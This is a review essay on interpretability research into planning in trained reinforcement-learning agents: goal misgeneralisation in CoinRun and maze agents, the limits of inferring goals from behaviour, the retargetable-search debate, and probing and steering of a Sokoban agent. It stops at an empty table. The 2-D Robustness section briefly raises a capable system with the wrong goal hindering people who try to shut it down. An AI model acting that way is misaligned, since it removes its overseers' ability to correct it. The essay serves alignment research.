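# Evidence of planning inside trained agents, apart from what they plan for

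## Why behaviour alone cannot separate competence from goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. The agent is usually a neural network that takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available action, such as a step up, down, left or right. This mapping from observations to action probabilities is the agent's policy. Designers assign a number, called the reward, to certain events, for example +1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and training adjusts the network so that its policy collects more reward.

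In recent years, researchers have begun to look for planning inside trained networks. Planning here means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and evaluating their consequences. Researchers have found possible evidence of it in networks that play chess, push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and walk mazes. These findings are interesting, and hard to interpret, because they might show how competent an agent is separately from what its goals are. A goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour is directed at, which may differ from the reward in training. Competence is how well an agent can bring about outcomes, whichever ones it pursues. For example, a strong chess player who skilfully loses a game on purpose is still competent but has an unusual goal.

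Researchers have few tools for looking inside a network. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations, such as the square an agent will enter next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, describes the method as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring how the output changes. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measure the effect. In steering, they edit activations or the network's learned weights to change behaviour in a predicted direction.

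All of this is laborious, and nobody would need it if competence and goals could be read off from what an agent does.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Sometimes an agent visibly keeps its skills but fails to pursue the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

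They call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible at all. A second agent, a mouse in a maze, trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner, went to that corner when the cheese lay elsewhere. Letting the cheese vary within a small region around the corner did not cure the habit; the mouse relied on location until the region was quite large. (Other researchers later examined the internals of a maze agent of this kind.)

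Even in CoinRun, running to the end of the level is equally consistent with two goals, "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which favours "move right". The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. So the two outputs had learned different proxies for the coin, and only the policy's proxy was visible in how the agent moved.

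### Agents and devices

To say that an agent is competently pursuing some other goal is to interpret it, and Langosco and colleagues wanted a test for the interpretation. They took one from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who compare two ways of explaining the same trajectory, that is, the same record of situations and actions. To describe a system as a device is to give a table from observations to actions: if there is a wall in front, turn right. To describe it as an agent is to name a reward function and assume that the system mostly takes the best action for it. Each kind of description assigns the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the candidates of that kind:

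P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d), summed over candidate devices d

Here τ is the trajectory and w is each candidate's prior weight. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as misgeneralising its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and the agent description fits its trajectories better, on average, than the device description.

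"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" tests its definition on trajectories in a 20 by 20 grid, generated by rule rather than taken from trained networks, and the test classified them correctly. One set followed the shortest path to where the goal used to be. Its negative log probability (lower means better explained) was 14.1 under the agent description and 30 under the device description, giving a probability of 0.9999 for "agent". Another set moved at random except when it came upon a memorised path. Its negative log probabilities were 72 under the agent description and 69 under the device description, and the probability of "agent" fell to 0.07.

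It did so using a list of candidate goals that contained every accessible square of the grid. The result depends on this list, as the original experiments of Orseau and colleagues show more clearly. They had only four goals, balloons of different colours. In one trajectory, a moving triangle set out for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal per trajectory, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description 64.5. Lower scores are better, so the test classed the triangle as a device. When the researchers allowed goals to change midway, the agent description scored 30.3, and the test classed the triangle as an agent even though its movements were the same. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the test still classed it as an agent. It treated the extra thirty steps as error because none of the four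 goals explained the detour. A longer list might have included a goal for which the detour was the best route.

Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Even a system classified as an agent may not plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without the program's search through future moves. The network is entirely reactive, but saying "it wants to win" is a much shorter way to describe it than listing its weights.

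### Two axes without a measure

The distinction between the two failures predates these experiments. *2-D Robustness*, a short note that Mikulik posted on the AI Alignment Forum in 2019, proposes replacing the usual single measure of robustness, the difference between a system's score in familiar conditions and its score in new ones, with separate axes for capability and alignment. In new conditions, a system can lose capability and simply break, or it can stay capable but become less aligned. Mikulik considers the second failure more dangerous because a capable system with the wrong objective might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because it would be preferable for some systems to become totally confused than to pursue the wrong objective capably.

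According to the note, the single score has one advantage, which is that anyone can compute it, whereas the two axes have no "obvious way" of being tied to measurable quantities. A commenter suggested measuring capability by inferring the system's reward function from its behaviour in the new conditions, then training a fresh system on that function and counting the steps it needs to match the original system's performance. The inference would use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Like other proposed measures of competence, this one requires identifying the goal first.

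### One policy, several explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a limit on how far such methods can go. They write about people, but their mathematics applies to any policy. They split what produces a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy if p(R) = π.

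Take a single choice between two actions, calling or folding in a hand of poker, and suppose that the player calls.

| Explanation | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner with reward R | 1 | 0 | takes the highest reward | call |
| Perfectly bad planner with reward −R | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest reward | call |
| Indifferent planner with no reward | 0 | 0 | calls whatever the reward | call |

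The poker player may be fully competent and value calling, may value folding above calling and get it exactly wrong, or may have no preference between them, which leaves nothing to be competent at. Observing more hands does not help, because we can define a reward function R that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The CoinRun agent can likewise be described as perfectly competent at running right, or as valuing every action except the one it takes next and so choosing wrongly every time.

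For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observing behaviour therefore cannot by itself rule out any reward function. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of a milder ambiguity, in which the same behaviour is optimal under two reward functions in the environments observed so far. If the agent behaves optimally, observing it in enough different environments removes this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the complete policy from the start, so further observation would add nothing. They also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the observer then adopts on the agent's behalf, there is some reward function under which its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, is at least half the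 worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out contrived ones such as a perfectly bad planner. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains π already contains a program for π, since applying p to R produces it. Given π, a few more lines produce each of the three pairs in the table. For the perfect planner, those lines are "score 1 if the action is the one π takes, otherwise 0" and "take the highest score". Each of these degenerate pairs is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest explanation. Similarly, turning any sensible pair (p, R) into its mirror image (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative.

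Program length depends on the programming language, so the result needs a "reasonable" language in which the few extra lines really are few. The claim that the explanation people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones is also a conjecture, based on the number and intricacy of human biases. Counting running time as well as length does not favour the sensible explanation either, as an appendix to the paper shows. Singling it out would take what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. No amount of observation supplies these, but people evidently share some, since they judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree.

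A commenter under *2-D Robustness* uses that last point to reply that the theorem rules out the naive decomposition, but people usually have more information than it assumes. They can prompt a model differently or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the task it failed, and see whether it then succeeds. Robots that plan by searching often do badly in a new domain because the search is too hard for their algorithm, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that they want to fail. This seems right as a description of good practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Fine-tuning produces a new policy, and treating it as evidence about the old one assumes that a little training uncovers a skill rather than creating it. That may be a very good assumption, but it can't be derived from the agent's actions alone.

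*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments. The bounds use only behavioural data, but they depend on assuming that a world model inside the agent guides it, meaning information that predicts what its actions will lead to. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines capability relative to a utility function. One of its lemmas considers two utility functions that share their optimal policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere. Training on the intended function may then produce an agent that is robustly capable with respect to the other one, and that agent misgeneralises in some new environment.

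### Scoring a proxy goal

To decide whether an agent has failed from incompetence, experimenters usually guess the goal it has learned and score it on that goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides a careful example. It compares standard training, on levels from a fixed distribution, with training in which an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high. In one maze, the cheese usually lies in the top left corner. Standard training misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere, whereas every adversarial method tested worked at 1%.

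Low reward on the altered levels could have meant that the mouse was unable to navigate them. To check, the researchers confirmed that the policies did well on ordinary levels, then rescored the altered levels using a proxy goal that had played no part in training (+1 for first reaching the corner, or +1 for reaching the dish). Proxy scores were high where true scores were low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the policies had kept enough capability to pursue the proxy, and the evidence strongly supports this for these two mazes. But the result is clear only when researchers guess the right proxy goal. If both scores had been low, the mouse might have been incompetent, or it might have been competently pursuing a goal that nobody had thought to score.

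In their third environment, Keys and Chests, the guess is hard to make. The mouse uses one key on each chest, and only chests earn reward. Training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the altered levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so that a mouse that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a proxy goal "difficult to define" here because good play includes some detours for keys, and the longest worthwhile detour depends on how heavily delayed reward is discounted. They sketch a proxy that gives 1 − η for a key and η for a chest, but η can be any number between 0 and 1, so this describes a family of goals. They settled on reporting the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, reasoning that it could use no more than three.

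That number is suggestive, but it also fits a mouse that picks up keys along the way and is bad at finding chests. Langosco and colleagues built the version of the game that this one is based on, and their agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent could have had collecting keys as its goal, or it could have failed to tell a usable key from a picture of one, and its trajectory would be the same either way.

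Testing agents on more goals helps to separate competence from goals, but only up to a point. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Agents like these have what can be called preferences, and training history predicts much of what they prefer. But the scores reflect only which object an agent reached first, so if a network detects crosses more readily than rings, the agent will appear to prefer crosses.

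### What an algorithm adds to its actions

Competence and goals may not separate neatly inside an agent, just as they don't in its behaviour. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets to themselves and reject the bad ones. It accepts the split between capability and goal as a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint, but notes that judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, which is a matter of capability.

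An agent's internals, however, contain evidence that its actions lack, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate at the end of their paper. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that she will. In this hand one reward is the exact negative of the other, yet the call is compatible with both. If Alice were a program a few lines long, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. Anyone who could read the code could tell which version was playing.

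A trained network is readable in this sense, since every activation can be inspected. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that the reading of Alice's program relies on the variable called "probability of winning" being what its name suggests. A network's activations have no names, so a researcher has to establish by experiment what each one represents and whether the policy uses it.

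## Deciding what would count as planning that is independent of a goal

Before researchers look for planning inside a network, they have to decide what would count as finding it. An invented example makes the possible criteria easier to compare. A robot moves around a grid with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5, starting at A1 in the bottom left corner. It observes the walls and a battery charger, which stays at E5 in the top right corner throughout training. The trained robot always goes up column A and then along row 5, which takes eight moves.

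Three programs could produce this route. The first is a table with a memorised move for each square, such as "at B5, go right". The second is a goal-specific planner, which works out possible routes around the walls and takes the shortest one to E5. E5 is a permanent part of its procedure. The third is a goal-general planner, which finds routes in the same way but reads the destination from a separate memory slot that happens to contain E5.

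### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, defined planning by three conditions so that they could look for it in a network that plays Sokoban. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Both planning robots meet all three conditions, but the table meets none because it is a collection of heuristics, which are rules that pick an action from features of the present state without working out what follows.

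Much of the reinforcement learning literature uses a stricter definition, in which an agent plans only if it chooses actions by consulting an explicit world model. A standard example is DeepMind's MuZero, which runs a tree search over possible futures using a learned model of its environment. The Sokoban network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the environment, so under this definition it could not count as planning whatever happened inside it. Bush and colleagues require the agent to predict the consequences of its actions, but allow it to do so by any method.

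This change seems sensible, because the word "explicit" partly concerns how an agent came to have its model. Bush and colleagues call a world model explicit if it depends more on handcrafted elements than on learned ones. A definition can also be too loose. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) uses "planning" for any algorithm that spends extra computation to improve predictions or behaviour without new data. A robot that replayed old experiences overnight to correct its table would count as planning under that definition, even if it never considered a future move while walking. Bush and colleagues exclude such offline improvement and study only planning at the moment of decision.

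Looking for a world model instead would not settle the matter. The term is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give that idea a precise form. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, and the goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching C3 and then E1. They assume that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy alone, an observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

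√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An observer can estimate how likely a move is to succeed by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals and inferring from each choice which goal was more likely to succeed. If the move succeeds half the time and the agent achieves its goals at least 90% as often as an optimal agent would (δ = 0.1), the error in the estimate is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals and about 0.07 for one that can handle 101. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only at goals about the next state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

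The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any architecture, so it would cover a lookup table that listed a good move for every square and every sequence of targets, even though such a table forms no plans. A world model in their sense is information that someone could extract from the policy, and the agent need not use it when choosing a move.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of planning inside networks often run together four claims:

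- a probe can decode the agent's future actions from its activations;
- this information affects the present action;
- an identifiable procedure builds the plan;
- that procedure accepts different targets.

Each calls for its own kind of experiment, and evidence for one may leave the others open.

Decoding requires only a probe, but it is the weakest evidence of planning. A probe could predict all eight of the table robot's moves, because the robot's current square fixes the rest of the route. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point about language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task involves no planning. Comparing the probe with one given only the raw observation helps to show that the network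 has computed something itself.

To find out whether the network uses what it has computed, researchers have to intervene by patching, ablation or steering. If one of the planning robots has an activation that represents crossing C5, and removing it changes the robot's first move, the robot is using look-ahead, meaning that information about future moves helps to choose the present one. Hanna and Ameisen set a similar standard for language models. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce both that word and a suitable context before it. In one of their tests, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct. When the researchers zeroed the features representing the planned word, models that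 had correctly chosen "an" did worse. Multiplying those features by five greatly improved performance where models had wrongly chosen "a".

Two networks can behave in much the same way even if only one of them looks ahead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Earlier research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and that suppressing them produced a different line ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, also produced a rhyme, "a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation. They also don't count a case as planning if suppressing the feature yields nonsense. This precaution is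 useful for work on game-playing agents too, because damaging a network usually disrupts its plan along with everything else it does.

Even a clear causal effect does not show that the agent built the plan. Suppose the table robot had memorised an upper and a lower route, with a single activation to select between them. That activation would predict moves several steps ahead, and editing it would change the route, but the robot would not have worked out either route itself. Evidence for a planning procedure comes from watching a plan develop during the network's computation and tracing which weights extend it or reject parts of it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist that breaks the Sokoban findings down in this way, with separate items for whether the agent refines its plan over successive internal steps, revises an infeasible or inferior route,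 and extends several partial plans in parallel. An agent could pass the checklist's probing items and still fail all three of these.

Bush and colleagues test their conditions for planning by probing the agent, watching its plans form, and steering it. The conditions do not include a change of target, so a planner that works for only one goal meets them as well as one that works for many. The only claim about independence from goals is that the same procedure accepts different targets.

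Moving the target alone is a weak test of that claim. If the charger moves to E1, four squares to the right of the start, the table robot and the goal-specific planner still go to E5. The goal-general planner goes to E1 if it fills its destination slot by looking for the charger. But nothing in training required it to do so, and it may have learned to fill the slot with "top right corner", in which case it would also go to E5. This would be goal misgeneralisation, as in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and an observer could not tell from this one test that the robot could plan a route anywhere else.

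| Change | Table | Goal-specific planner | Goal-general planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger moves to E1 | goes to E5 | goes to E5 | goes to E1 if the slot tracks the charger, otherwise to E5 |
| New wall at C5 | gets stuck at B5 | takes another eight-move route to E5 | takes another eight-move route to E5 |
| Researcher writes E1 into the destination slot | has no slot | has no slot | goes to E1 |

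The test with the new wall distinguishes the robot that uses a memorised table from the robots that plan, and editing the slot distinguishes the planners from each other. An agent's retargetability is how reliably it goes to a new target after such an edit. Retargetability has to be interpreted alongside evidence about how the agent builds its plans, because a robot with 25 memorised tables, one for each destination, would pass the editing test perfectly and still get stuck at the new wall.

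A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have edited the wrong activations or the destination may be spread across many weights. Even the goal-specific planner has parts that would serve many different goals. Its methods for representing walls and extending routes would work equally well for E1, and only the final comparison between routes depends on E5.

### The case for a search that accepts new targets

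In 2022 there was already debate about whether training tends to produce anything like the goal-general planner. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed that researchers might find a search process inside an advanced AI system, find the system's internal representation of the goal they want it to pursue, and point the search at that representation. The proposal works only if such a search exists. A follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

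Wentworth's definition concerns inputs and outputs. He treats evaluating consequences as the way to check whether a search is working, not necessarily as a step within it. One commenter, Oliver Sourbut, objected that the definition seems to include formulas that give the best answer without weighing alternatives. The robot with 25 tables arguably fits it too. A network could therefore be retargetable in Wentworth's sense without planning in the sense of Bush and colleagues.

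Wentworth's first reason for expecting general-purpose search is that training favours compact policies. If a policy needs few parameters, the rest can vary freely, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one. When the training problems are varied, a few general parts need fewer parameters than many specialised ones. In the grid, if each of ten squares may or may not contain a wall, there are 1,024 possible layouts. A table needs entries for every layout, while a route-finding procedure is the same length however many layouts there are.

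A further reason, and to my mind the more interesting one, is that search is recursive.

Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. An agent with a single, permanent final goal would therefore still benefit from a search that accepts many targets. Even the robot whose charger never moved has to be able to find a route to C3 in order to reach E5 by way of C3.

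In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, has only weak arguments in its favour, and is probably false of the systems that matter. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans, so planning consists mostly of generating a few good candidates, and training may tune that part to one goal. Shah also asked why training wouldn't build in goal-specific shortcuts if the system only ever has one goal.

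Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone could give its search a new objective, such as maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. Its methods for judging moves would then be useless, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing. Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness in a comment on the follow-up post, saying that the usual training methods favour networks with small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs.

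Wentworth replied that Shah's point about cost applies to brute-force search, which generates whole plans and discards the bad ones. Practical algorithms such as A*, a standard method for finding paths, extend partial routes and use search heuristics, which are rules of thumb about which possibilities to examine first. One general way to produce these rules is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so a search of the real maze can begin with squares that are closer to the target in a straight line. This rule depends on the environment but works for many targets, including both E1 and E5 in the robot's grid.

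The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Vendrov accepted that general methods for producing search heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained systems, but thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. (The Sokoban network is recurrent.) Shah asked what would be left to retarget if the system was constantly setting its own subgoals. Wentworth answered that researchers would change only the outermost call, which starts the whole search, and leave the system free to set subgoals as before. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work this way, but still expected most systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role.

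Wentworth's reply is convincing where the possible goals resemble each other. Straight-line distance helps a robot reach any square, but it helps little if the goal is to visit as many squares as possible before the battery runs out. A search can therefore work for every destination on the grid and still be specific to the goal of reaching a destination. Any claim that a network's planning is independent of its goal has to specify the range of goals, and an experiment that changes only the target's location supports the claim only for goals that differ in location.

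## Reading a plan from the activations of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues applied their three conditions to an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8 by 8 grid containing walls, four boxes and four targets, and has to get every box onto a target. When it steps into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

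### The network and the first signs of planning

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced this architecture in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to find out whether an agent could learn to plan without any component designed for planning. It consists mainly of three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one moment to the next. Each layer's memory, called its cell state, has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. The layers are also convolutional, which means they update every square by applying the same small set of weights to that square and its eight neighbours. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board through a shortcut.

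Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the memory carries over from move to move. After the third tick, a final set of weights turns the result into a probability for each action. The design includes no world model, so any planning has to arise from training on reward.

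Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, reasoning that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion training steps, their DRC agent solved 99% of new levels. A large non-recurrent image network solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, the DRC solved 6.5% fewer new levels than familiar ones, compared with 33.5% fewer for a version with one layer and one tick. Training levels always had four boxes, but the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

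The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues forced the trained agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same board repeatedly. The agent then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve. This result is more telling because the researchers had built the medium set by discarding every level that a small network could solve within ten attempts with its memory erased at each step. Reacting to the current board therefore tends to fail on the remaining levels.

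Still, a collection of heuristics might also benefit from extra ticks, for example because information about distant walls needs time to spread across the grid. Bush and colleagues therefore trained their own DRC on 900,000 levels and examined its activations. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels from the ordinary, unfiltered set.

### Labels taken from what the agent later does

To train a probe, researchers have to guess what the network might represent. Sokoban's rules are local, since what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, and the network's memory has a place for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would take the form of notes attached to squares, and they defined two concepts:

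- Agent approach direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it will not step there again.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.

The labels are based on what the agent did, and are assigned after it finishes the level. Suppose a board has columns A to D and rows 1 to 3, with the agent at A2, the only box at B2 and the only target at C3. The agent moves right, pushing the box to C2. The agent then walks down to B1 and right to C1, and moves up, pushing the box onto the target.

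| Square | Approach direction at the start | Push direction at the start | Approach direction after one move | Push direction after one move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | right | right | never | never |
| B1 | down | never | down | never |
| C1 | right | never | right | never |
| C2 | up | up | up | up |
| The other eight squares | never | never | never | never |

C2 is empty at the start, but its push direction is already "up" because a box will be there one move later. The target C3 is labeled "never" because the box stays on it. B2 loses both its labels after the first move because the agent has stepped onto it and will not return.

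These labels do not depend on what anyone thinks the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent had pushed the box into a corner, the labels would have recorded that route in the same way.

### When a probe learns the task itself

The probes are linear. For each of the five classes (the four directions and "never"), a probe has a list of weights w and computes a score w · g from the activations g at a square. It predicts the class with the highest score. A probe for one square takes 32 activations as input, so it has 160 weights, and a probe for a 3 by 3 patch has 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

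Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore report F1 scores averaged over the five classes, which gives "up" as much weight as "never". The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true cases that it finds).

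High scores could still mislead, because a probe can learn to do the task itself. In the example above, the 3 by 3 patch around C2 contains a box on the left and a target directly above C2. A probe given this patch could learn that boxes tend to go up from such squares, and this rule would often work even if the activations held only a copy of the board. Bush and colleagues checked for this by training baseline probes of the same kind on the raw board. The baseline scores show how well a linear probe can do from the visible position alone. A one-square baseline receives only the contents of that square, so it cannot distinguish C2 from any other empty square.

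Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each class produces these results:

| Concept and view | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach, 3 by 3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push, 3 by 3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

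The one-square baseline for agent approach scored 0.90 on "never" and zero on up, down and left, so it had learned little beyond the most common answer. Widening the view to nine squares roughly doubled the baselines' scores, which shows that a probe can learn some of the task from the surrounding squares. It improved the probes that read activations much less, so the network seems to store information about a square's future at that square.

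The baseline does not rule out the possibility that the activations contain useful features of the position, such as whether a box can move up, from which a linear probe could guess the route more easily than from the raw board. A stricter control would apply the same probes to an untrained network. Bush and colleagues did something similar when they trained new probes on versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The scores were lower at first and mostly rose early on. However, the early agent also behaved differently, so its scores may have been lower because its behaviour was harder to predict.

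Bush and colleagues also used this procedure to test and reject the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe, but did only slightly better than their baseline. The agent appears to organise its plan by place, like arrows drawn on a map, rather than by time.

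### How the arrows change from tick to tick

Decoding every square at once produces a map of arrows, which usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing or wrong. Bush and colleagues decoded the map after successive ticks, mainly in levels they designed to make the changes easy to see.

Some routes grew forward from a box, and others grew backward from a target until they met a box or a partial route growing forward. Several routes could grow during the same tick because a convolutional layer updates the whole board at once, whereas standard search algorithms usually extend one position at a time.

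Routes also changed when they could not work. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over later ticks, a longer route around the corridor replaced the short one. In another level, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target. One of them could not reach any other target, and after a few ticks the map showed the other box going to a different target.

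The researchers then altered levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the map changed in some levels but kept the longer route in others. Maps formed even after the researchers had removed the agent from the board, although some later faded.

Hand-picked examples like these don't show how often the maps change in this way, so Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the decoded maps matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well, which shows that they were settling on the route it would eventually take. The maps could settle on a poor route in the same way, so a rising F1 score doesn't by itself show that the plan is getting better.

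A further experiment linked settling to success. Each level had a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earns immediate reward but seals the corridor. The researchers built 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. The agent needed no extra thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but it needed three when the length was 14. In examples from the longest corridors, the path in the map grew backward from the far end. When it reached the entrance, the arrows changed so that the agent would push the near box out of the way. If the extra steps only made the network's activations less noisy, there would be no obvious reason for longer corridors to require more of them.

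### Steering the agent with the probe's weights

A probe's weights for a class also give a direction in activation space, so researchers can use them to write as well as read. To make the network represent "up" at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "up" to the 32 activations there:

g′ = g + w(up)

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. In 200 levels, the agent chose between two paths to walk, and in another 200, between two routes for pushing a box to a target. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route at every step. They also wrote a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent went the long way and finished the level. For comparison, they repeated the edits using randomly initialised probes scaled to a similar size.

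| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
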